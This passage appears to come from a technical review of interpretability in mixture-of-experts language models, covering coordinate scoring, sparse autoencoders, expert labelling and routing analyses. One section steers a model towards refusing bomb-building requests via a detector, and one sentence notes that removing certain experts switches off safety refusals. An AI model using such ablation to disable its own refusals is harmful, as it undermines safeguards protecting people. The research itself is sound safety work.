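To measure how readable a coordinate is, Mankash and colleagues ran the model on 1,024 new sequences and, in each sequence, kept the token where the coordinate was highest. They ranked these tokens by the coordinate's value and showed the passages around the top 20 to a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote a description. The same model then rated how well the description fit the next 20 passages, from 0 to 10. The average rating divided by ten is the raw score, $r$.

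A description such as "computer code" might fit almost any coordinate in a model trained half on code. The paper therefore also rates each set of passages against a description written for a different coordinate in the same layer. If this borrowed description scores $q$, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

If the correct description scores 0.60 and the borrowed one 0.20, specificity is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.50. Specificity is 0 when the correct description does no better than the borrowed one, and 1 when the correct description gets a perfect rating.

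This corrects for overly broad descriptions. However, the judge is never shown passages where the coordinate is inactive, so specificity, unlike detection scoring, does not directly test for false alarms.

### Coordinates and dictionary entries at the same place

For the direct comparison, Mankash and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on every layer of one dense model and one MoWE model. Each SAE receives the 768 numbers that the layer is about to add to the residual stream, the same vector whose coordinates the judge scores. It has 12,288 entries and keeps 38 active, the number of experts that run in MoWE. As a control, they applied a random rotation to the vector and scored the new axes, which carry the same information. Each row below covers 100 units from each of the 19 layers:

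| Model | Unit | Raw score | Borrowed description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Output coordinate | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Dense | Rotated coordinate | 0.567 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Dense | SAE entry | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| Standard experts | Output coordinate | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Standard experts | Rotated coordinate | 0.633 | 0.484 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | Output coordinate | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
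| MoWE | Rotated coordinate | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| MoWE | SAE entry | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |

MoWE's coordinates score 0.148 above the dense model's (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.204) and 0.255 above those of standard experts (0.185 to 0.333). They also score 0.035 above the entries of the dense model's SAE, but that interval runs from −0.002 to 0.070, so the two are about equal. Fitting an SAE adds 0.114 to the dense model's score and only 0.032 to MoWE's. By this measure, MoWE's coordinates therefore already provide most of what the SAE adds to the dense model.

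The difference was smaller for a separate set of TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream after each block. Entries from the MoWE model scored 0.523 and those from the dense model scored 0.506, and the interval for the difference includes zero. A researcher who fits SAEs to the residual stream would gain little from using a MoWE model.

### Why routing alone did not help

Standard experts have the least specific output coordinates of the three models, and a random rotation of those coordinates is just as specific. The result was similar in a smaller pair of models, where standard experts had lower prediction loss than the dense model but scored only 0.193 in the one layer tested, compared with 0.388 for the dense model. Sparse routing improves prediction but does not by itself make output coordinates readable.

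This is expected, because standard experts can write in any direction and nothing pushes their outputs to line up with the axes. It is more surprising that they score below the dense model. Mankash and colleagues found that 56% of the top passages for the standard experts' coordinates were code, and that different coordinates often shared the same top sequences. A description of code therefore fits many coordinates, which raises the borrowed score.

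The result holds only for output coordinates. It is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding that experts' hidden neurons are less polysemantic, because a nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, while each output coordinate mixes all the neurons.

Outputs are also a poor place to look for readable units in a dense model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest sets of units that account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons were enough, and the neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE entries.

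Mankash and colleagues did not score hidden neurons in any of their models. Their baselines show that MoWE makes output coordinates more readable, but not that those coordinates are more readable than the best native units of a dense or standard expert model.

### What the scores depend on

Nearly all the differences in specificity come from the scores of the borrowed descriptions. The raw scores in the table lie between 0.57 and 0.63, and MoWE's own coordinates have a lower raw score than their random rotation. If MoWE had the dense model's borrowed score of 0.317, its specificity would be 0.416, and about three quarters of its lead would disappear.

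The borrowed scores are between 0.14 and 0.16 for the three kinds of unit that are usually inactive (the MoWE coordinates and both sets of SAE entries) and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the others, which are nonzero on nearly every token. Sparse activity alone could cause this difference. A token with an unusually large output vector gives high values to many coordinates of a dense layer and may appear in the top passages for all of them. In a MoWE layer, the same token can affect at most 38 coordinates. Different coordinates then have different top passages, so borrowed descriptions fit worse, whether or not the coordinates stand for clearer concepts.

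The rotation control can't distinguish between these explanations, because rotating a MoWE output both changes the axes and removes the sparsity. One could instead keep only the 38 largest coordinates of the dense output for each token and score those. Paulo and colleagues did something similar with neurons in Gemma 2 9B, using their own scores. Keeping the 32 most active neurons instead of 256 raised the median fuzzing score only from 0.59 to 0.62, while SAEs reached 0.73 to 0.76. This suggests that sparsity has a small effect, though their scoring uses no borrowed descriptions.

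The MoWE paper also contains a counterexample. Some of its residual-stream SAEs use an L1 penalty instead of TopK and have 27 to 37 active entries per token. Their borrowed scores are about 0.3, and their specificity is lower than that of random directions. Low average activity is therefore not enough, although these SAEs may have relied on a few entries that were active very often.

It would also help to know how a MoWE model with a random, untrained router scores. In a similar check on SAEs, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs fitted to language models with random weights often scored about as well as SAEs fitted to trained ones. The entries of the SAEs fitted to random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues,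 2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for an SAE whose dictionary directions were kept close to their random starting values, compared with 0.90 after full training. A random router would probably also send similar tokens to the same experts, so its coordinates might be fairly easy to describe.

The SAEs that nearly tied with MoWE's coordinates were trained quickly, on about 12 million vectors, and are not strong ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens and had 0.1% dead entries. In the MoWE paper, 52% of entries were dead in the dense model's SAE and 70% in MoWE's. The judge scored only live entries with enough examples, so dead entries don't directly lower the average, but better training might well improve the live ones.

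The MoWE SAE's task was also easy. Its input has at most 38 nonzero numbers and it can use 38 entries at a time, so it could copy the input exactly with two entries per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. That would take 1,536 of its 12,288 entries. Consistent with this, it left only 0.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.2% for the dense model's SAE. Its small gain in specificity may come partly from splitting coordinates by sign.

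The SAEs have 16 times as many units as the layers have coordinates, and it is unclear how much this affects an average score per unit. Paulo and colleagues found that increasing an SAE for Gemma 2 9B from 16,000 to 131,000 entries raised the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores stayed about the same across sizes, even for dictionaries with fewer entries than dimensions. If larger dictionaries do have an advantage, matching one with only 768 units is a good result for MoWE. But the average doesn't measure how many concepts the units cover, and the dense model's SAE has about 5,800 live entries per layer.

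Specificity also reflects only a coordinate's highest values. A MoWE coordinate is active on an average of 5% of tokens, or about 50,000 in a sample of a million, but the judge sees only 40 passages. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on top examples are more specific but often fail on weaker activations, and that testing only on top examples hides this problem. MoWE coordinates can also be negative, and the scores don't show what a strongly negative value means.

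The judge scored one trained model per architecture. The confidence intervals come from resampling layers and units within those models, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

### Tracing a prediction about angles

Mankash and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates can help explain and change predictions. They first asked the judge to label all 14,592 coordinates in the MoWE model, 768 in each of 19 layers, and got labels for all but 30. They fixed these labels before choosing any examples.

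Given "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. At the last token, 722 coordinates are active. The researchers set each one to zero in turn and recorded how every later coordinate and the score for "degrees" changed. From these effects and the coordinates' labels, they chose a path of four coordinates in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, labelled "numeric literals", "measurement numbers", "quantity and measurement", and "measurements and distances".

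Removing any one of the four coordinates reduced the next step on the path more than removing at least 95% of the other active coordinates in the same layer did. Removing all four lowered the model's logit for "degrees" (its score before conversion to a probability) by 1.79. For 1,000 random groups of coordinates from the same layers, the 95th percentile of this drop was 0.148.

The prediction itself changed much less, with the probability of "degrees" falling only from 0.715 to 0.670. If the other words' scores had stayed the same, a drop of 1.79 would have lowered it to about 0.30. The scores of competing words must therefore have fallen nearly as much, so "degrees" dropped only about 0.21 relative to them. The four coordinates have a large effect on the output, but most of it isn't specific to "degrees".

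In a second test, the researchers took the seven largest positive values from the angle prompt and added them at the same coordinates while the model processed "A rectangle has four". The model normally predicts "sides", with a probability of 0.226, and ranks "degrees" 166th. When they multiplied the added values by 1.5, "degrees" ranked first. None of 500 random sets of coordinates in the same layers, given the same values, had this effect.

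The coordinates clearly affect the prediction here, but the change is imprecise. "Degrees" became the top prediction with a probability of only 0.098, so most of the probability was spread over other options. The researchers chose this example after screening 76 prompts, and 1.5 was the first multiplier they tried that worked. They note that their significance tests don't correct for these choices.

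### Steering towards a refusal

The last experiment combines a detector for requests about building explosives with a fixed change to the model's activations. The requests come from ten sentence templates, each filled with 20 dangerous objects, such as a bomb, and 20 harmless ones, such as a wooden birdhouse. The experiment uses four templates to train the detector, one to set its threshold and five to test it.

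The best detector is a linear classifier that uses as few coordinates as possible:

| | MoWE | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates used by the detector | 15 | 28 |
| Dangerous requests detected, of 100 | 99 | 86 |
| False alarms, of 100 | 8 | 1 |
| Refusals of dangerous requests with detector and steering, of 100 | 99 | 2 |

The MoWE detector catches more dangerous requests but also raises more false alarms. The test was easy for both detectors because every object appears in every template, so the phrasings were new but all the dangerous objects had already appeared in training.

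To steer the model, Mankash and colleagues first gave it one request about a bomb, followed by the start of a refusal, "I apologize, but I am". They stored the seven coordinate values that were largest in absolute value at the last word. Each test request ended with the assistant saying "I am", and they added the stored values at that point. They counted a refusal if the most likely next word was "unable", "sorry", "not" or "afraid".

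Without steering, MoWE refused none of the 100 dangerous requests by this measure. Applying the stored values to every dangerous request made it refuse all 100. With the signs reversed, it again refused none. Applying the same values to random coordinates produced 6.8 refusals on average, so the choice of coordinates matters. With the detector deciding when to steer, the model refused 99 dangerous requests and 9 harmless ones.

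In all 99 of the combined policy's successes, the next word was "not". Six of the seven coordinates have labels related to auxiliary verbs, contractions, negation or similar function words, so the stored values may represent the grammar of "I am not" more than a decision to refuse. The experiment also stops before the model finishes the sentence. According to FAIRC's *Dense 768, 19 Layers*, the page for the released dense checkpoint, that model has no instruction tuning, so it never learned to refuse requests the way a chat assistant does.

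The dense model's failure is also hard to interpret. Seven values are a much larger share of MoWE's 722 active coordinates than of the dense model's 14,592, where any useful signal is probably spread over many coordinates. Researchers usually steer dense models by adding a whole direction, such as an SAE entry, which changes many coordinates at once. The experiment shows that changing seven coordinates can have more effect in MoWE than in the dense model, but it doesn't compare MoWE's coordinates with a direction from the dense model's SAE.

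## What experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models respond to

MoE-X, Monet and MoWE change the expert layer to make it easier to interpret, but most mixture-of-experts language models use ordinary experts trained only to predict text. Researchers disagree about what these experts respond to. Herbst and colleagues conclude that people can interpret such models one expert at a time, while Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that each expert handles a collection of unrelated features. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things: the neurons inside an expert, the expert's output as a whole, or the router's decision to run it.

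### Superposition in toy expert layers

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended Elhage and colleagues' toy models to expert layers. Each input is a list of $n$ features, most of them zero. Expert $e$ compresses the list to $m$ numbers with a matrix $W_e$ and expands it again with the transpose:

$$\hat{x}_e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e^\top W_e\,x + b_e\big)$$

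A router picks which experts run, and the model adds up their weighted reconstructions. A feature can interfere only with others in the same expert, whereas in a dense model any two features can interfere.

With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the dense model stored more than one feature per dimension. Models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts had less superposition, and it decreased as the number of experts grew. This was partly because the expert models stored fewer features. The dense model had a lower reconstruction error than the expert models at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

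All three expert models ran 20% to 25% of their experts, so this comparison shows the effect of more and smaller experts, not of running a smaller share of them. The evidence on sparser routing comes from even simpler models, with two or three features and one active expert. As Chaudhari and colleagues added experts, up to three, these models represented features with less superposition. The models with experts mostly shifted gradually between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension, whereas dense toy models switch abruptly.

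Even so, across 100 models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature free of superposition, and 387 represented exactly one. When the router started out with a separate group of features assigned to each expert, the number of experts with no such feature fell to 335.

In theory, enough experts can remove superposition completely, with one expert for every combination of features that might occur together. With 100 features and ten-dimensional experts, that would take about 17 trillion experts.

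Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition, even if a feature is spread over several neurons, so their results don't concern individual neurons. The toy model applies no nonlinear function to an expert's $m$ numbers before expanding them, so rotating them leaves $W_e^\top W_e$ and the output unchanged. Nothing in the model therefore encourages features to line up with individual neurons.

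### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues studied neurons in real models with sparse probing. For each concept, such as "inside a LaTeX fraction", they found the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple classifier on only those neurons. If a classifier using one neuron works nearly as well as one using 64, the concept probably has its own neuron. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX, code and simple properties of text such as capital letters.

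A single neuron was often sufficient in models with experts, but much less often in dense ones. OLMoE-1B-7B scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Sparser routing was also associated with higher scores. Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128.

The method favours experts, partly because it counts only the tokens that the router sends to each one. A neuron can therefore score perfectly but have low recall, as in the chess models, because other experts handle most occurrences of the concept in ordinary text.

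The filtering can also unbalance the data. The samples start with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but an expert may receive mostly tokens that have it. If 90% of the expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept gets an F1 score of 0.95, whichever neuron it uses.

The last problem is that Herbst and colleagues report the best expert in the best layer for each concept. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to select from, while OLMo-7B has only 32 layers. The samples contain 5,000 tokens, so an average OLMoE expert receives about 625, with about 156 used for testing. Qwen3 has 6,144 experts, with about 78 test tokens each. The best of thousands of scores on such small samples will be high partly by luck. This effect grows as routing gets sparser, which could produce some of the trend with sparsity.

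A later experiment is less affected by these last two problems. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, probed for 20 user preferences, such as formal or casual style. They also picked the best expert by its test score, but they had about 100,000 tokens per concept, so the average expert had more than a thousand for testing. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives a score of only 50% for always answering yes. Models with experts still did better than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, including when the probe used a single neuron.

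Neurons in experts are therefore probably less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, at least on the tokens their expert handles. The size of the difference is less certain.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues reason that if an expert has fairly clear neurons and receives a restricted set of tokens, its overall function should also be describable. Their labelling method needs no trained dictionary. It ranks passages by the largest update the expert makes to the residual stream at any token, $p_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$. A language model is given 20 of the top 40 passages, along with the words the expert's output makes more likely, and writes a one-sentence label. A second model is then given ten of the remaining top passages and ten passages from other experts in the layer, and picks the ones that fit the label.

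Most of the experts tested in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had F1 scores above 0.8. One OLMoE expert helps close LaTeX brackets, and another completes chemical and biological words with endings such as "-amine". A Qwen3 expert responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues call these fine-grained task experts because their labels describe particular operations more often than broad subjects.

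The practical case for labelling experts is strong. OLMoE has only 1,024 experts in total, while each SAE that Lasy and colleagues trained for it has 32,768 entries for a single layer. Labelling experts requires forward passes and calls to a language model, but no training. As with Monet, there is no reconstruction error.

To check the labels, the team had the language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview write 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, based on the expert's label, and then checked the prompts by hand. In each prompt, a trigger word should activate the expert and a target word should follow. In "the elephant in the room", for example, "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target's score. It didn't run on 80% of the prompts written for other experts.

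Both numbers should be compared with a baseline. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. If the router used all experts equally, an expert chosen at random would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens, so 80% inactivity on the control prompts is unremarkable. The experts' consistent activity on their own prompts is more informative, because it suggests that the labels predict something about routing. The test measures each expert's direct contribution to the target word, but doesn't remove the expert to see whether the prediction changes.

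Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But dividing clusters more finely can't reduce this kind of measure and usually increases it, so experts that specialize in broad domains could produce the same pattern.

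Some of the failed labels describe only part of what an expert responds to. One OLMoE expert was labeled "achievement and overcoming verbs" because words such as "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in its passages. The expert also responds to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the label scored 0.18. Another expert got a label about abbreviations such as "i.e.", which accounted for 11 of its 20 passages. The other passages included the "j" of "jungle" and the drive letters of file paths.

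### Two hypotheses about routing

Lasy and colleagues note that text has far more fine-grained features than a layer has experts, so many features must share each expert. Under their domain specialisation hypothesis, these features belong to one coherent domain, such as medicine. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which they favour, an expert handles many largely unrelated features.

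One of their arguments is that features that rarely occur together can share weights with little interference, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Bruises and diodes seldom appear in the same context, so one expert can handle both, whereas symptoms and diseases would interfere more often. This is a plausible reason to mix unrelated features, but related features may need similar computations, which is a reason to keep them together. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by what the tokens have in common or by the processing they need.

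The other argument is that load balancing gives every expert some text from every domain. Suppose a training batch contains only a few documents, all of them code. The load-balancing loss still pushes the router to use every expert equally, so the router has to spread the code over all of them. The same happens with law or medicine in other batches.

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that load balancing affects how much experts specialise by subject. Training software often computes the load-balancing loss separately on each small part of a batch, which may hold only a handful of documents. Models that Qiu and colleagues trained this way used their experts in nearly the same proportions for code, maths and literature, and no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15. When they computed the loss over the whole batch instead, many experts had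 frequencies above 0.2 on maths. Perplexity also fell, from 8.167 to 8.038 in the smallest model.

Balancing over a small random sample from the whole batch gave almost the same perplexity, 8.041, so the variety of the text matters more than the number of tokens.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest why. Write each token's vector as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the part that all tokens in the batch share. The shared part pushes every token towards the same experts. To balance the load, the router has to give it the same score for every expert:

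$$W_r\,\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every score doesn't change which experts the router selects, so $\mu$ doesn't affect the choice. If every document in the batch is code, $\mu$ includes much of what makes code different from other text.

This means experts are mixed partly because of how developers train them, and balancing over more varied text should make them more coherent. It also means the argument applies to OLMoE, which was trained on batches of four million tokens, only if the training code balanced over smaller pieces.

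### Twenty features for each expert

To test their hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues use SAEs to find the features that lead the router to each expert. An expert runs if its score $h_i(x)$ beats $\tau_i(x)$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The margin is $m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$. For an SAE entry $f$ with activation $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, they estimate its contribution to the margin as

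$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\;d_f \cdot \nabla_x\,m_i(x)$$

This is roughly how much the margin would fall if the entry were inactive. They rank entries by how much larger each entry's average positive contribution is when the expert runs than when it doesn't, and assign each entry to at most one expert.

A language model then describes the entries, and an algorithm sorts the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled a single coherent domain, its 20 most predictive entries should all be in one cluster. If the entries were a random draw from 50 equal clusters, they should occupy

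$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Experts therefore seem to have some theme, but each one covers many different kinds of feature.

Neither reference point is quite fair. Both models run an eighth of their experts on each token, so an average expert handles one token in eight, and a domain that large would probably span several of the 50 clusters. A medical expert's tokens might fall into separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs. But clusters differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance below 16.6, so the experts may be closer to a random mixture than they appear. Shuffling the selected entries among the experts would give a better baseline. The result rules out one narrow topic per expert, but not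 a loose preference for some topics over others.

Lasy and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from SAE entries whether each expert would run. For layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 score was 0.19 with only the strongest entry per token and 0.73 with all 128 active entries, so routing depends on many features. They also compared the tokens each expert received from 16 text sources, such as GitHub and arXiv. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the corpus.

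### How well a description predicts the router's choice

RouterInterp, the method the paper is named after, turns these entries into a description of each expert. For each of the expert's top 45 SAE entries, a language model receives a group of passages in which the entry is active. The expert runs on some of these passages and not on others. The model merges the patterns it finds into one description. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the expert; 15 of them do.

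| Basis for the description | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages grouped by SAE entry | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the largest expert output (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the SAE. Without the grouping, descriptions based on passages where the expert ran scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. In a small check of 150 examples, human raters agreed with the scoring model about as often as with each other.

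The descriptions are still far from complete. Precision was 0.47 with one of the SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, so more than half of the predicted activations were wrong. The published description of one randomly chosen expert lists bruises and other medical conditions, the ends of brand names, electronic components, and "technical and structured writing", which covers code, mathematics, law and science. A list this broad may match many passages without explaining why the router chose this expert.

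Much of the gap between these F1 scores and the 0.8 and above that Herbst and colleagues report comes from the balance of positive and negative passages in the tests. Always answering yes scores 0.67 on their test, which has ten of each, but 0.26 on RouterInterp's, which has 15 positive and 85 negative passages. At RouterInterp's precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64, the scoring model wrongly accepts about 13% of the negative passages. With equal numbers of each kind, the same error rates would give an F1 score of about 0.72.

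The choice of positive passages probably explains much of the rest. Herbst and colleagues test their labels on passages from an expert's top 40 out of about 62,500. Lasy and colleagues test theirs on any passage where the expert runs, and their scoring model also uses a stricter standard for a match. Under these conditions, 19% of the labels that Herbst and colleagues' method produced for OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero.

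### Whether the findings conflict

The results about neurons and routing are compatible. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so it could have one that responds only to LaTeX brackets and another that responds only to injuries. Each neuron would be monosemantic, even though the router would send the expert several unrelated kinds of input. Lasy and colleagues make this point about the toy models too. If features interfere only within an expert, grouping unrelated features is one way to keep each of them clear.

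The low scores that Mankash and colleagues found for standard experts concern yet another unit, the coordinates of the layer's output.

| What researchers measured | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Interference inside toy experts (Chaudhari and colleagues) | Less superposition with more experts | Higher reconstruction error than the dense model |
| Single neurons (Herbst and colleagues, Islam and colleagues) | Less polysemantic than dense neurons | Counts only tokens that reach the expert |
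| An expert's largest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | One sentence usually describes them | Covers a tiny share of the expert's activity |
| All the router's choices of an expert (Lasy and colleagues) | Many unrelated features | Uses an SAE and loose baselines |

The claims about whole experts conflict. If a one-sentence label described everything an expert does, it should also predict when the expert runs, and Lasy and colleagues show that labels often don't. A narrower version of Herbst and colleagues' claim could still be true. An expert may run on many kinds of token but make large changes to the residual stream for only a few kinds, and its label would describe those few. Scoring the same label separately on an expert's strong, medium and weak outputs would test this.

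Some of the apparent conflict arises because a feature can depend on a few experts even though each of those experts contributes to many features. Researchers have found experts that respond more to one language than to others, and experts whose removal switches off safety refusals. Lasy and colleagues argue that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else.

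Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured both directions in six models. They treat each neuron much like a dictionary entry, with a coefficient $z$ (the router weight times the activation) and a fixed output direction $v$. For text from each domain, such as medicine or code, they rank neurons by

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t z_t^2}\;\lVert v \rVert$$

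where the sum runs over tokens. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from one domain, but by only 15% to 24% between domains. The agreement within a domain exceeded what the choice of experts alone would produce by 22 to 40 percentage points, so the samples also agreed on particular neurons inside the experts.

Zhou and colleagues found that 66% to 83% of the neurons their ranking listed for only one domain were in the 13% to 23% of experts where that domain was over-represented. The router also sent those experts more text from that domain. They still contained neurons for other domains, so they were only partly specialized. The domains are broad, and the ranking doesn't show that any neuron has a single meaning.

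Stronger claims that experts don't specialise need some caution. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of the most heavily used experts for nine subject areas of MMLU. On average, about 87% of the experts on at least one of two areas' lists were on both. But the main analysis records routing at the last token of each question, and in a multiple-choice test that token may be the same piece of formatting whatever the subject.

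A single layer may also be too small a unit. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) grouped tokens by the highest-scoring expert in each of nine successive layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with that meaning, even though the expert in any one layer responds to unrelated concepts. With 32 experts per layer there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and the sample had only 10 million tokens, so the model must already represent two tokens that share a path very similarly. Some coherence within groups is therefore expected, though the grouping across languages is notable. A path also has no fixed output direction, so it is less like a dictionary entry than a neuron is.

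An ordinary expert, then, resembles a small block of a dictionary more than a single entry. Lasy and colleagues suggest that using far more experts, as Monet does, may be one way to bring each expert closer to a single entry. For models that already exist, Bistras and Johnson instead give each expert a small dictionary.

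## NR-SAE: one dictionary for each expert of a trained model

Mudide and colleagues' SAE has to learn a router because it is applied to dense language models, which have none. A mixture-of-experts model already has a router, trained with the rest of the model. Bistras and Johnson reuse that router in NR-SAE, which gives each expert of a trained model a small dictionary and uses that dictionary only when the expert runs.

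The NR-SAE experiments use Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google DeepMind with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active per token. Each layer has 128 routed experts, eight of which run on a given token, and one shared expert that always runs. The experiments cover the routed experts of one layer, the fifteenth of thirty.

### Eight open dictionaries

Let $y_i$ be the output of expert $i$ before the router's weight scales it. If the router selects expert $i$, dictionary $i$ computes

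$$\hat{y}_i = W^{\text{dec}}_i\,\mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i u + b_i)\big)$$

The formula leaves out an offset that all dictionaries share. In the SAE version, $u$ is the expert's output $y_i$, which the dictionary reconstructs. In the transcoder version, $u$ is the layer's input $x$, from which the dictionary predicts the expert's output $y_i$.

Each of the NR-SAE's 128 dictionaries has 512 entries, for a total of 65,536. For each token, the NR-SAE selects four entries from each of the eight open dictionaries, or 32 of the 4,096 available. Fewer than 32 may be active, because ReLU can set some of the selected scores to zero.

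The router stays frozen, and its weights $g_i$ enter only the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum g_i^2\,\lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum g_i^2\,\lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over all tokens in a batch and the eight experts selected for each token, and $\bar{y}$ is the average output over all experts. Explained variance is one minus the same ratio computed on the evaluation text, so higher is better.

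*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) gives some reason to expect the router's choices to be informative. When a token $x$ goes to expert $i$, the gradients for that expert's row of the router and for its input weights are both multiples of $x$, so the same tokens shape both. The paper also reports that, in three trained models, an expert's neurons received stronger inputs when the router had given that expert a higher score. Load balancing weakens this link, because the balancing loss changes every row of the router on every token. Of two otherwise identical models, the one trained with this loss had router rows nearly three times as similar to one another.

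### What the three controls hold fixed

An NR-SAE might do well just because it stores many entries, or because it searches only a few at a time. Bistras and Johnson compare it with three other layouts that also select 32 entries per token. Two of these layouts choose dictionaries by routing rank, which orders the selected experts from 1 (highest router score) to 8 (lowest).

| Layout | What determines the dictionary | Dictionaries × entries | Entries stored | Entries considered per token |
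|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | Expert | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Wide rank control | Routing rank | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Narrow rank control | Routing rank | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Shuffled control | Expert, reassigned for each passage | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 |

The wide rank control has as many parameters as NR-SAE, so any advantage NR-SAE has over it can't come from having more parameters. The narrow rank control considers as many entries per token as NR-SAE, which rules out an advantage from the size of the search. The shuffled control matches NR-SAE in both parameters and entries considered per token, but it doesn't keep each expert paired with the same dictionary, so expert 76 might select dictionary 12 in one passage and dictionary 101 in the next.

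Bistras and Johnson trained each layout three times on ten million tokens of web text and measured explained variance on another 250,000:

| Layout | Reconstructing the output | Predicting it from the input |
|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank control | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank control | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled control | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The worst NR-SAE run beat the best run of every control on both tasks, so the lead isn't due to the random seed. But even the best layout leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained.

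The largest gap is in prediction against the shuffled control, but it is the least informative. All eight open dictionaries receive the same input, and nothing in that input indicates which of the eight outputs a shuffled dictionary should predict, so its best prediction is an average of them. If the eight outputs were unrelated and equally weighted, that average would explain one eighth of the variance, or 0.125, close to the measured 0.118.

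The shuffled control is more useful for reconstruction, where each dictionary receives the output it has to rebuild. An average dictionary trains on 625,000 expert outputs in both layouts, but its 512 entries serve one expert in NR-SAE and all 128 in the shuffled control. As a result, the control's explained variance is 0.131 lower.

NR-SAE leads the wide rank control by only 0.038 in reconstruction, and that control is at a disadvantage. Any expert can appear at any rank, so each of the eight rank dictionaries must cover all 128 experts with 8,192 entries. That leaves 64 entries per expert, compared with 512 in NR-SAE, and the eight dictionaries probably learn many of the same entries. A single dictionary of 65,536 entries, shared by all ranks, would avoid this duplication without using the expert's identity. It would be slow to train, but without it we can't tell how much of the lead comes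 from using the expert's identity and how much from splitting the control by rank.

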